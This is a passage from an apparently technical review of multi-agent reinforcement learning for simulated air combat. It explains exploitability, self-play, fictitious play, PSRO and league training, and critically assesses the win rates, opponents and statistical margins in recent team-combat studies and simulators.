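| B | 30% | 50% | 70% | 70% (A) | 20 points |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% (B) | 20 points |
| Half A, half B | 40% | 60% | 50% | 60% (A) | 10 points |
| Equal mixture of all three | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% (any) | 0 |

A developer who trains only against B will end up with policy A and can truthfully report that it wins 70% of its matches against B, but A wins only 30% of its matches against C.

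In this contest A is the best response to B, and C is the best response to A. *Exploitability* measures how much a best response gains compared with balanced play. For a symmetric contest like this one,

e(π) = max_μ P(μ beats π) − ½

where π is the fixed policy and μ ranges over every possible opponent. A's exploitability is 0.7 − 0.5, or 20 percentage points. The equal mixture, which picks one of the three policies at random before each match, has an exploitability of zero. If both sides use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is also the equilibrium of this game. Some researchers add up what both sides could gain, including Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*. On that definition, a match between two copies of A has an exploitability of 40 points.

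A strategy can be hard to exploit and still not win often. If you knew that your opponent would always use B, you would do much better with A than with the mixture. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) compared 43 programs written for rock-paper-scissors tournaments, in matches of 1,000 throws. Choosing at random is almost impossible to exploit, but it only breaks even on average. The strongest program, Greenberg, finished 288 points ahead on average by exploiting weaker programs, and the program that did best against it won by fewer than four points. The paper argues that evaluators need to know both the average result and how exploitable a program is. That seems right for air combat too, since a team may meet both predictable opponents and ones that have studied it.

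### Scripted opponents and plain self-play

A scripted opponent follows rules that people wrote. It takes little compute and behaves consistently, and because it never learns, the team faces a stable task. But the team learns a best response to that script, which may be equivalent to learning A.

A script also stops being useful once the team beats it reliably. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show this with the Elo model, the rating system used in chess. If d is the learner's rating minus the opponent's, and α is a positive constant, the learner's chance of winning is

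P = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd))

A small improvement in rating raises the win rate P in proportion to the slope of this curve, αP(1 − P). The slope is 0.25α at a win rate of 50% but only about 0.01α at 99%, so the same improvement changes the win rate about one twenty-fifth as much, and the algorithm has far less to learn from. The same is true when the opponent wins 99% of the time.

In plain *self-play*, the learner fights a current copy of itself, so the opponent always matches its level and improves with it. This has worked very well in chess and Go. It relies on skill being *transitive*, meaning that a policy that beats the latest version also beats all earlier ones.

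That assumption fails in the cycle. A learner that starts with A switches to C, which beats A, and then to B, which beats C. Because A beats B, the learner returns to A on the third step, even though each new policy wins 70% of its matches against the one before.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric game in which one side's gain is the other's loss can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. They add that cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or have hidden information, and air combat has both features. Presumably, flying more precisely helps against every opponent, while the value of a particular plan depends on what the other side is doing. The size of each part in a given simulator has to be measured, and one team's win rate is not enough to determine it.

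A neural network may also forget how to beat an old opponent once it stops training against it, even if nothing about the game requires this. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested several ways of choosing opponents for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. Plain self-play produced agents with high ratings, but these agents were more likely to lose to their own past versions.

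### Fictitious play

One remedy is to train against the opponent's whole history. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds in every round to the average of the other's past moves. If both sides start with A in the cyclic game, and a fixed rule settles ties, they play A once, C three times, B five times, A seven times, and so on. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact pattern for rock-paper-scissors, which has the same structure.

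In fictitious play, each side's current choice never stops cycling, but the average of its choices settles down. After nine rounds, each side has used A once, C three times and B five times, and the best response to that mixture wins 54.4% of its matches. After 900 rounds, the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and the best response wins 50.4%. Making the mixture a tenth as exploitable therefore took a hundred times as many rounds. The mixture is the safe result for a developer to keep, because the latest policy alone still loses 70% of its matches to some opponent.

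Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play approaches equilibrium in every two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Convergence can be extremely slow, however. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that exploitability always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Wang built a game with ten actions per player in which it shrinks only as fast as 1/t^(1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that the exponent can be as small as you like. In their game with 76 actions it is 1/8, so reducing exploitability to a tenth eventually takes a hundred million times as many rounds. The researchers designed these games to make fictitious play slow, and it may converge much faster in ordinary ones. But you can't tell from a proof that a method converges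 whether it will do so within a realistic training budget.

*Fictitious self-play* applies the idea to learned policies by storing past versions of a policy and training against all of them equally. Heinrich and Silver combined it with neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016). Their method approached equilibrium in Leduc poker, a small version of poker, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged.

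### Pools and difficulty-matched sampling

A developer who stores opponents must decide which policies to keep and how often to train against each one, as *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) sets out. The stored set, called an *opponent pool*, can hold scripted opponents as well as past versions of the learner.

Playing them all equally often wastes a lot of computing time. After long training, most of the pool consists of old versions that the learner almost always beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore match opponents by difficulty, a method they call prioritised fictitious self-play. If w_B is the learner's current win rate against opponent B, the chance of playing B next is

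f(w_B) / Σ_C f(w_C)

where the sum covers every opponent C in the pool, and f is a weighting function. One type of function favours the hardest opponents, and its simplest version is f(w) = 1 − w. Another, f(w) = w(1 − w), favours opponents close to the learner's own level. For a pool of three opponents, they give these shares of training matches:

| Opponent | Learner's win rate | Equal weights | Hardest first | Closest match first |
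|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 33% | 3% | 12% |
| Y | 50% | 33% | 34% | 65% |
| Z | 10% | 33% | 62% | 23% |

Favouring hard opponents also changes the learner's objective. Suppose a pool holds a hundred opponents and only one of them exploits a serious weakness in the learner. Raising the win rate against that opponent from 10% to 50% increases the average over the pool by only 0.4 percentage points, so a learner trained on the average gains little by fixing the weakness. Weighting by difficulty pushes it towards doing reasonably well against every opponent. However, the learner can then spend most of its time losing to opponents far above its level, which is why Vinyals and colleagues use the closest-match rule for struggling agents.

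Weighting by difficulty can also bring back forgetting, because an opponent that the learner always beats gets no matches. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2026) address this by mixing the hardest-first rule with some equal sampling. They trained one small four-rotor drone to catch another and the other to escape. Over three training runs per method, policies trained against pools balanced pursuit and evasion better than policies trained against only the latest opponent, whether or not the sampling favoured hard opponents. This is useful evidence for pools in a flying task, but each side had a single aircraft that always had the other's relative position and velocity.

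### Policy-space response oracles

A pool records which policies exist, but it doesn't say which combination of them is worth preparing for. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) calculate this from the results of matches within the pool. The method comes from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, and it repeats four steps:

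1. Simulate matches between the policies in the pool and put the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of the policies, typically its equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against that mixture, whose members stay fixed.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

If PSRO starts with only A in the cyclic game, training against A finds C. Because C beats A, the equilibrium of the new pool is all C, and training against C finds B. The pool now contains all three policies, and its equilibrium is the equal mixture. No new policy can win more than half its matches against that mixture, so the process stops after two rounds of training with a mixture that can't be exploited. PSRO has to find every policy in this game before it can stop, but the hope is that in larger games a small part of the possible policies will be enough.

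The 2017 paper shows that several older schemes differ from PSRO only in how they weight the earlier policies that a new policy trains against. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives a form of self-play, and weighting all the earlier policies equally gives fictitious play.

Training only against the equilibrium can leave a new policy weak against older policies that have no weight in it. When the pool contained A and C, all the weight went on C, so the next policy, B, never trained against A and loses to it 70% of the time. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the pool at least a small share of the matches. Balduzzi and colleagues instead suggest training each policy that has weight in the equilibrium only against those it beats or draws with, so that the pool develops a variety of strengths. In two games about dividing resources, this produced better pools than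 ordinary PSRO, and plain self-play did worst. But when they kept all the policies that self-play had produced along the way, self-play slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO in one of the games. Some of the benefit may therefore come from keeping old policies.

The table of results can take a lot of computation to fill. With K policies for each of n players, it has Kⁿ entries. For a four-against-four fight with ten policies per player, that is 100 entries if each side counts as one player, but 100 million if each aircraft does.

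### League training

AlphaStar's developers added agents whose only job was to find weaknesses. In *league training*, a whole population of agents learns at the same time, and regularly saves frozen copies to a shared pool. The agents differ mainly in whom they play:

- *Main agents* are the ones that the developers intend to use. They play one another and the stored policies, with extra matches against opponents they used to beat and no longer can.
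- *Main exploiters* concentrate on beating the main agents. They don't need to be good against anyone else.
- *League exploiters* play the whole pool, looking for strategies that nobody in it can beat.

The exploiters return to their starting networks from time to time, so that they can learn to exploit a new weakness without carrying over the behavior that exploited the last one. In the cyclic game, if the main agent had settled on A, a main exploiter would learn C, which beats A, and the main agent would then have to train against C too.

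After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server. During training, the league's main exploiters became less successful, and the main agents improved against opponents that weren't used in training. Both trends suggest that the agents became harder to exploit. But the matches with humans were anonymous, and Vinyals and colleagues say these matches don't directly measure how vulnerable AlphaStar would be to people who played it repeatedly. A military opponent would have strong reason to test a system repeatedly for weaknesses.

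Copying this success would be difficult. The league trained twelve agents at once, each on 32 of Google's specialised processors, and produced almost 900 stored players. Every agent also began by imitating human play from 971,000 recorded games, which Vinyals and colleagues found critical to performance. An open air combat project would probably struggle to get a comparable set of recorded fights. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes training a league for the same game with five learning agents. It generated matches at about a seventy-third of AlphaStar's rate and learned from them at about a thirtieth. A league that small may not produce the range of opponents that makes the method worthwhile, even if it has all the right types of agents.

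### How far the theory covers teams

The strongest guarantees apply to two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum expected result whatever the opponent does. In fictitious play, the players' average strategies approach such an equilibrium. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO reaches an equilibrium in any finite game if it trains new policies against the equilibrium of its current pool and always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. However, a fight between learned teams departs from the assumptions behind these results in several ways.

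A team can be treated as one player only if its members can coordinate their choices. Suppose a team wants to choose among plans A, B and C with equal probability, and each plan works only if every aircraft follows it. The team has to make one random choice that all its aircraft know. If four aircraft choose separately, they will all pick the same plan only once in 27 attempts on average. They could agree on the choice before take-off, but policies that act separately won't do this unless the designers provide for it.

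Treating every aircraft as a separate player doesn't restore the full guarantee. With more than two players, or in a game that isn't zero-sum, PSRO can still reach an equilibrium, but a player that keeps to its equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed a certain result if the others change theirs. Fictitious play also loses its general guarantee of convergence. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. It does converge when all players share the same reward, although *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that convergence can take exponentially long in the worst case for a wider class of games that includes these. It may also settle on a poor equilibrium, as in the earlier example, where the partners score 0 when they could have scored 8.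 Lanctot and colleagues found in 2017 that agents that learn independently overfit to the other agents in their training run, and that the problem gets worse as each agent observes less of the environment.

Reward shaping can break the zero-sum assumption even with one aircraft on each side. If both aircraft lose reward whenever a threat is close, both can gain by staying apart. They may then learn an equilibrium of the shaped game that is weak evidence of who would win a fight.

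The theory also assumes that a player can find a best response. For a team with partial observations, this means solving a Dec-POMDP, which is intractable in the worst case. Reinforcement learning at best finds a good response, and it may miss one that depends on close coordination, so exploitability estimated with learned opponents is only a lower bound. In the rock-paper-scissors study, each program's worst result against the other entrants revealed, on average, about 75% of the exploitability found by eight learners trained for that purpose. When a search finds no improvement, the appropriate conclusion is one that Bighashdel and colleagues quote from earlier work: "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (Nash equilibrium).

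A pool of opponents is always finite. If it contained only A and B, A would look like the better policy in every respect, and no one could tell from the results that C exists. Larger pools reduce this risk but can't rule out a missing opponent. Czempin and Gleave found that larger pools made policies somewhat harder to exploit in a simple game but took more computation.

### Reading a win rate when the opponents change

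Papers often show win rate rising during training. If the opponent is fixed, a rising curve means the team is getting better at beating that opponent. If the opponent is also learning, the curve can rise because the team has improved, because the opponent has got worse, or because the team has learned to exploit a quirk in the current opponent while becoming weaker against everyone else. In plain self-play, the win rate stays near 50% whether or not the team improves, because the two sides are copies of each other.

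Difficulty matching also distorts the training win rate. The learner in the table of three opponents would win 52% of its training matches with equal weights, 46% with the closest match first, and 27% with the hardest first, although its policy is the same in each case. The sampling weights change as the learner's results against the pool change, so its win rate can stay flat or even fall while its policy steadily improves.

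Elo ratings don't solve the problem, because they give each policy a single number and predict results from the difference between two numbers. A, B and C each win half their matches against the group as a whole, so they get equal ratings. Elo therefore predicts an even contest between any two of them, when in fact one wins 70% of their matches and the other wins 30%.

An evaluation is more informative if it keeps some opponents out of training and tests saved versions of the policy against that same group throughout. Reporting the result against each opponent also helps, because an average can hide a very poor result against one of them. Testing the final policy against its earlier versions shows whether it has forgotten how to beat them. None of these tests finds an opponent that nobody has thought of, so the most demanding check is to freeze the final policy and train new opponents to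 beat it.

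## What the simulated team experiments found

Most published studies of learned teams use an easier test than that. Researchers train a team in their own simulator, play it against opponents they already have, and report its win rate. In the most recent papers, headline win rates range from 83% to about 90%. These rates depend on the opponents, the maximum match length and the definition of a win, all of which vary between studies.

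### Two against two at long range

ACE-MAPPO and DRG-MAPPO both come from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and three researchers worked on both. Li and colleagues published ACE-MAPPO in May 2026, and Liu and colleagues published DRG-MAPPO that September. Their contests are nearly identical. Two aircraft start at each end of an area 200 km long and 100 km wide. A side wins by eliminating the other or by having more aircraft left when time runs out, and the contest is a draw if both sides have the same number left. The time limit is 900 seconds for ACE-MAPPO and 800 seconds for DRG-MAPPO. The policies choose from ten or twelve commands, and a conventional controller flies the aircraft.

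The two methods differ in what an aircraft can observe. Under ACE-MAPPO, it observes only its own state, the nearest opponent and the nearest incoming threat. With no information about its teammate and no memory, it can't tell whether its partner is alongside, far away or out of the fight, and it can't respond to what its partner is doing. The central critic can still steer training towards habits that suit a pair, but "cooperation" here can only mean that both aircraft follow the same rule and that the rule works well for two.

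DRG-MAPPO gives each aircraft its teammate's relative position, speed and heading, and treats everything it observes as a graph. Each aircraft and each threat is a node, described by a list of numbers. A *graph attention* network then works out how much each node should influence the others. It calculates a relevance score sᵢⱼ for every pair of nodes and turns the scores into weights:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

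If three nodes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the network combines their information in those proportions. Training adjusts how the network calculates the scores. The attention step works for any number of opponents in any order, although this helps only modestly with four aircraft in total.

An upper policy then gives each aircraft a role, such as "leader" or "supporter". In the equations the roles are numbers, and the training objective doesn't tie any number to leading or supporting, so the names are an interpretation of how the aircraft behave.

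Liu and colleagues also say that their aircraft learn to concentrate on one opponent without any explicit reward for it, but the designers put some of this behaviour in themselves. As an extra training task, the network learns to predict which opponent a hand-written formula ranks first, and that formula favours an opponent the team is already engaging. As evidence of coordinated tactics, each paper describes one illustrated match against a rule-based team, which shows that the tactics can occur but not how often they do.

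### Who the opponents were

ACE-MAPPO trains against an opponent pool that starts with a single rule-based policy, which the laboratory wrote itself and calls an industry-leading expert. Whenever the learner is winning more than half its matches against this expert, the algorithm adds a copy of the learner to the pool. At intervals, it also makes several copies of the learner's policy with small changes, mostly random, and tests them. If the best copy does clearly better than the learner's current policy, the algorithm moves the current policy part of the way towards that copy.

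The algorithm measures an opponent's difficulty by its win rate against the rule-based expert, and mostly picks opponents near a target difficulty that rises as the learner improves. Like an Elo rating, this single scale can't represent a cycle. If the expert played like B in the earlier example of three policies, A would have a difficulty of 70% and C only 30%, although C beats A. When the pool is full, the algorithm tends to drop opponents whose difficulty is far from the learner's own, so it may discard the old opponents that would show what the learner has forgotten.

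The win rate settled at about 0.9 after some 1,000 of the 2,500 training episodes. Li and colleagues calculated it over the latest 100 training matches, against opponents chosen by the curriculum. They meant those opponents to be close to the learner's level, but a team that wins 90% of its matches is stronger than its opponents, so the pool had probably become fairly easy.

Li and colleagues also trained a variant without the curriculum, using only opponents of fixed difficulty, and it won often too. They attribute this mainly to overfitting to a single strategy. That is plausible, but they report no matches between the variant and other teams that would test it. By the same reasoning, a high training win rate doesn't show that the full method generalises either.

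Li and colleagues' main evidence for generalisation is a round robin with 1,000 matches from random starting positions. ACE-MAPPO beat ordinary MAPPO, a version of MAPPO with memory, another method that combines evolution with reinforcement learning, and a set of independent learners. Its margin was widest against the independent learners. The round robin is a weak test of generalisation, because the rivals had trained against the same curriculum opponents as ACE-MAPPO and so probably had few habits that were new to it. None of them had trained specifically to beat it. The round robin is more useful for comparing the training methods, because they all had the same opponents to learn from.

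The comparison may favour ACE-MAPPO even as a test of methods. According to Li and colleagues, the algorithm plays 60 extra matches after every 20 training episodes to test the altered copies, or 7,500 matches over 2,500 episodes. The best copy's matches from each round are added to the training data. If the learning curves count only the ordinary episodes, ACE-MAPPO used about four times as much simulation as plain MAPPO.

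DRG-MAPPO's highest win rate during training was 87%. Liu and colleagues never name the opponent, but they mention "a single training opponent", and the other side in their illustrated match follows fixed rules. The 87% may therefore be a win rate against just one scripted opponent.

They also ran a round robin, with 200 matches for each pair of methods. DRG-MAPPO's opponents were ordinary MAPPO, MAPPO with graph attention, independent learners, QMIX, and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that updates the agents one at a time. DRG-MAPPO beat them all, with an average win rate of 69.9%. That is 17 points below the headline figure, but it is more informative because readers know which methods DRG-MAPPO faced.

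Liu and colleagues call 87% a state-of-the-art result. They cite ACE-MAPPO but don't name it among the rival methods, although it had settled at a nominally higher figure in almost the same contest. The opponents differed, so the two figures can't show which method is better. Direct matches between the two teams could show this, and the researchers presumably had both teams available.

### What a margin of error covers

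If a team wins a share p of n matches, the margin of error on its win rate is roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of the ranges calculated this way contain the true win rate. For a team that wins 87% of its matches, the margins are:

| Matches | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, in percentage points | ±6.6 | ±4.7 | ±2.1 | ±0.7 |

After 100 matches, the true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 94%. After 1,000, the range is about 85% to 89%.

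The formula assumes independent matches between a fixed policy and a fixed opponent or mixture of opponents. During training, the policy keeps changing, and in ACE-MAPPO the opponents do too. A peak win rate is even less reliable because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. If a team's true win rate stays at 80% and researchers measure it ten times, over 100 matches each time, the highest measurement will average about 86%. Playing new matches with the final policy avoids this bias.

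Running more matches against the same opponent doesn't help predict results against a different one. In the earlier example, even 10,000 matches between A and B would not show how A does against C.

The margin also leaves out variation between training runs. Suppose five training runs of the same method produce teams that win 87%, 80%, 91%, 74% and 83% of 1,000 matches each. Each team's figure is accurate to within 3 points, but the method's average of 83% has a margin of about 8 points because the runs differ so much. Neither Li and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a spread across training runs, so readers can't tell how much of their teams' advantage would remain if the training were repeated.

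### Larger and mixed teams at close range

Selmonaj and colleagues have worked on close combat since 2023, first with aircraft at a constant altitude and later in three dimensions. In both versions, each team has two types of aircraft, and a commander policy switches each aircraft between a few trained behaviours. Pierron and Lahire list the 2023 work as long-range combat, but the extended version describes it as close-range.

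In the two-dimensional version, the fighting policies trained against five levels of opponents. The first opponents stayed in place, the second moved and fired at random, and the third followed a script. At the fourth level, the opponent was a copy of the learner's own policy from the end of the third level. At the fifth, the opponents were a mixture from all the earlier levels.

The test of the commander was well designed because it came fairly close to measuring the effect of the commander's decisions alone. In three-against-three matches, both teams had the same trained behaviours and equal equipment. The learned commander chose when each of its own aircraft should fight or escape, while the opposing aircraft chose at random and fought about three-quarters of the time. The best of 16 versions won 63.7% of 1,000 matches, lost 16.2% and drew 20.1%.

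The same results could give three different win rates, depending on how draws count. The team won 64% of all its matches, or 74% if a draw counts as half a win, or 80% if draws are excluded. A paper that reports only one of these rates should state which one it is.

Some of the differences between the 16 versions are too large to be sampling error. A commander that considered the two nearest opponents won 63.7%, but one that considered three won 48.2%, although it had more information. The larger set of inputs and choices may have been harder to learn. The best version with one central controller for the whole team won 60.6%, which is 3.1 points below the best commander's result. The margin of error for a difference between two such results is about 4 points, so this experiment doesn't show that either arrangement is better.

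Selmonaj and colleagues also tested a partly shared reward, in which each aircraft received half of its teammates' rewards on top of its own. These teams did worse than teams trained with separate rewards, which a strict Dec-POMDP doesn't allow. During training, one aircraft type earned more than it had with separate rewards and the other earned less, which the researchers took as a sign of the credit assignment problem.

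The standard reward penalised an aircraft for destroying a teammate. In another experiment, Selmonaj and colleagues also penalised the victim. Friendly fire became less frequent, but the teams became more cautious and drew more matches. The researchers kept the standard reward because accepting some risk of friendly fire produced more wins. This choice harms nobody in a simulation, but it shows a limitation of win rates, since a match counts as a full win even if the team shot down one of its own aircraft.

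The move to three dimensions came with Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used JSBSim, an open-source program that simulates the physics of flight, and mixed F-16s with A-4s, an older and slower type. The aircraft had only cannon. Three low-level policies, for attacking, gaining a good position and defending, operated the flight controls directly. Researchers trained these policies one against one, at four levels:

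1. a scripted aircraft that flies towards random points
2. the same script, now pursuing the learner
3. self-play
4. "league-play", against opponents drawn at random from the policies of the third level

By the definition used here, the fourth level is opponent-pool training rather than league training, because no agent is dedicated to exposing weaknesses. Training at this level improved the policies. In single combat, the fourth-level F-16 attack policy won 64% of its matches against the third-level version and lost 15%. The corresponding A-4 policy won 56% and lost 19%. But the newer policies had trained against a pool that included the older versions, so these results only measure performance against familiar opponents.

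The commanders trained in three-against-three matches. Each considers only the two closest opponents and the nearest teammate, so the same policy can work in a team of any size. Selmonaj and colleagues tested it in larger teams without retraining and ran 1,000 matches in each setting. The table gives the percentages of wins, draws and losses.

| Team size | Commander trained with MA-SPO | Commander trained with MAPPO | Single-level policy |
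|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 90 / 3 / 7 | 88 / 3 / 9 | 0 / 2 / 98 |
| 5 against 5 | 87 / 4 / 9 | 82 / 6 / 12 | 0 / 5 / 95 |
| 10 against 10 | 83 / 6 / 11 | 80 / 7 / 13 | 0 / 6 / 94 |

MA-SPO, the researchers' variation on MAPPO, replaces clipping with a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the old one. Its 5-point lead over MAPPO in the middle row is clearly outside the margin of error, but its leads for the smallest and largest teams are within it. Even the 5-point lead was measured between particular trained teams and may not hold for the algorithms in general.

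A commander trained with three aircraft loses only 7 points with ten, which is impressive. However, the opponents used the researchers' own low-level policies, selected with fixed probabilities. They attacked 70% of the time, up from 40% in training, but they had no commander, so the ten opposing aircraft fought as individuals. The 83% result shows that a learned choice of behaviour beats a choice by fixed probabilities. It does not show how the team would do against ten aircraft that work together.

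The researchers let test matches run ten times as long as training matches, because the larger battles would otherwise have ended mostly in draws. Under the original limit, the same policies would have won far less often. The rise from 63.7% in two dimensions to 90% in three doesn't measure progress, because the opponents, weapons and time limits all changed.

The single-level policy won no matches, although it had full information. It also had to learn everything at once against strong opponents, while the hierarchical teams used low-level policies that had already trained through the four curriculum levels. The researchers chose not to test the parts separately, so the comparison shows that the combined method works but doesn't isolate the value of the hierarchy. In the two-dimensional study, they had trained a fighting policy without the earlier levels, and it did somewhat worse, so at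 least some of the benefit probably comes from the curriculum.

### Limits the studies share

Pierron and Lahire collected the limitations that researchers report in their own papers. These limitations concern sensors, scenarios, communication and computing time, and most of them apply to the team studies described here.

Of the 22 studies in their table, 11 use no radar model at all, and several of the others simplify detection or lock-on.

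Most scenarios are symmetric, with equal numbers on each side and often a single type of aircraft. This makes results easy to interpret, because two equally good teams should win equally often. But the results don't show how a team performs when it is outnumbered or has worse aircraft. Selmonaj and colleagues vary the aircraft types but always keep the numbers equal.

Many studies also assume that teammates can communicate perfectly or almost perfectly. Pierron and Lahire note that researchers haven't tested the resulting algorithms with interrupted or jammed links. Some work does restrict what teammates can share. In a 2023 study of team combat, Kong and colleagues limited each aircraft's radar range and let teammates communicate only within 6,000 feet of each other. B-ACE, an open simulator from 2024, doesn't let teammates share what they detect about the enemy. But neither restriction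 reproduces the unexpected loss, during a fight, of a link that the policy has come to depend on.

Only six of the 22 studies have open code. None of the work on WUKONG does, so outsiders can't check the simulator's assumptions about radar or missiles. Closed code also prevents outsiders from playing their own team against the published one, which is the most direct way to compare two methods, and from testing a frozen policy by training new opponents against it.

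Training takes a long time. Lockheed Martin's team, which came second in the AlphaDogfight Trials, needed nearly a month to train its low-level policies on a cloud machine with 64 processors and eight graphics cards, and up to another week to train the policy that selected among them. The processors were the bottleneck because they had to simulate the flight physics. Another group reported 18 to 21 days for each type of agent. Selmonaj and colleagues, in their three-dimensional study, needed about 10 hours for the first level of each low-level policy and up to 30 hours for each later level and each commander. Training all six low-level policies and two commanders one after another could therefore take about 660 hours on their 32-core machine, and five independent repetitions would take more than four months. Training times this long probably help explain why so few papers report several training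 runs.

### A shared simulator

An open simulator with standard opponents would remove some of these obstacles. In August, Sun and Tan (2026, *BVR Sim*) released one for long-range combat. Users set the aircraft, sensors, starting positions and opponents in a file, so another group can run the same match. The simulator includes several scripted opponents, ranging from one that flies straight ahead to one that pursues aggressively, so researchers can compare different methods against the same opponents.

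The simulator is also fast, running a two-against-two match 57 times faster than real time on one desktop processor. Sun and Tan trained two-aircraft teams for about 22.5 million steps. At the simulator's usual 0.4 seconds per step, that is 104 days of flying, which would take roughly 44 hours to simulate at the measured speed, excluding the time for learning. That speed makes repeated training runs much more practical. Results for ten-against-ten matches varied so widely that Sun and Tan warn against relying on the speed-up measured there.

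They compared their simulator with three other open ones and found that only theirs allows different aircraft models in one match. The comparison doesn't include the public close-combat code from Selmonaj and colleagues, which mixes two aircraft types.

The published experiments don't yet compare team methods. Sun and Tan trained one team with MAPPO and one with HAPPO, each in a single run, and recorded rewards but no win rates. They present these runs as a check that the software works and say the results provide no evidence of learned coordination.

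Their more informative experiment was one-on-one. They trained a policy only on the F-16, then had it fly four other aircraft types against the same rule-based opponent, with 960 matches for each type. As in the team studies, a conventional controller carried out the policy's commands. With a controller set up for each type, the policy won an average of 45.5% of its matches across the four new types. With the F-16's controller settings, it won 13.2%, and its win rate in the F-22 dropped from 80% to zero. The learned policy was the same in both cases, so win rates in such systems partly measure the quality of the controller. Differences in results between papers that use different controllers may have little to do with learning.

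BVR Sim also uses simplified models of radar and missiles, and its treatment of communications, electronic warfare and weather is incomplete. By default, the simulator assigns each aircraft an opponent to engage, so a team can't learn to divide the opponents among its members unless researchers extend the interface. The simulator's two versions, written in different programming languages, don't produce identical results, so groups that want comparable numbers would have to agree on one.

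Public reference opponents also have the same problem as a fixed script, because researchers can train against them, deliberately or through repeated adjustments. A useful comparison would therefore also need opponents that a team's developers have never had access to. Sun and Tan leave repeated training runs, tests of frozen policies and analysis of coordination to future work.

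## Whether trained policies hold up against new opponents

To learn how a trained team might do against an enemy, developers have to test it against opponents or under conditions that weren't part of its training. Researchers use four main tests.

| Test | What the policy faces | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out opponents | Opponents the developers kept out of training | The policy doesn't depend on the exact opponents it trained against | Results against kinds of opponent that nobody included |
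| Opponents from other training runs | Policies that learned separately, from other random starts or with other methods | The policy doesn't depend on the habits of its own training partners | Results against strategies that no run produced |
| Changed conditions | New starting positions, aircraft or team sizes | The policy doesn't depend on one setting | Results against new tactics |
| Fresh adversaries | Opponents trained only to beat the frozen policy | This search, with this much training, found no serious weakness | Whether a longer or different search would find one |

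Training a new adversary against the frozen policy is the most demanding test because it searches for a weakness, while the other tests find one only by chance. Suppose one plausible opponent in a hundred can exploit a certain weakness. A test against five opponents chosen at random will miss it 95% of the time (0.99⁵), and one against fifty will miss it about 60% of the time. Training can move toward that rare opponent in small steps because each improvement against the frozen policy earns more reward. The adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

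### Unfamiliar opponents in air combat

Tests like these seem to be uncommon in air combat research. Li and colleagues name poor generalisation as one of three key challenges for the field, but their round robin was a weak test of it. Sun and Tan tried new aircraft types, and Selmonaj and colleagues tried larger teams. These were useful tests of changed conditions, but the two sides always had equal numbers. None of these groups, nor Liu and colleagues, report training a fresh adversary against a final team.

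Even opponents held out of training may differ little from the training opponent. In *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024), a single aircraft trained against one rule-based opponent and then fought eight variants of it from 400 random starts. The variants differed in three features: height protection, an escape strategy and one manoeuvre. The aircraft came out ahead against all eight, but its performance "dramatically declined" in some conditions.

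The opponent's height protection rule made the most difference. The agent had learned to exploit this rule, so part of its success depended on that particular script. The manoeuvre hardly mattered, because the two aircraft were almost always too close together for the opponent to use it. Variants that differed only in the manoeuvre therefore behaved almost identically. If each feature could be on or off, one of the eight variants was the training opponent.

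*TempFuser* (2023) trained an agent to fly an F-16 in DCS, a commercial flight simulator. The agent trained against four aircraft and faced a fifth, the Su-30, only in the evaluation. The simulator's built-in routines controlled all the opponents, so the Su-30 handled differently but probably used similar tactics. The evaluation therefore tested the agent more against a different aircraft than against a new way of fighting.

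### Swapping opponents between training runs

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) tested simulated robots that learned to hop or run while a second network, the adversary, added limited disturbances to their actions. The adversary earned reward when the robot did badly.

Training against only one adversary is dangerous because the policy may fail when conditions change. For example, if a robot learns to walk east in a side wind that always comes from the north, it learns to push against the wind at every step. It may then fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south.

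After training, the researchers swapped adversaries between runs that had started from different random networks. Robots trained with one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against those from other runs. Robots trained with three adversaries generally held up against any adversaries they faced. The reward during training had not shown this difference.

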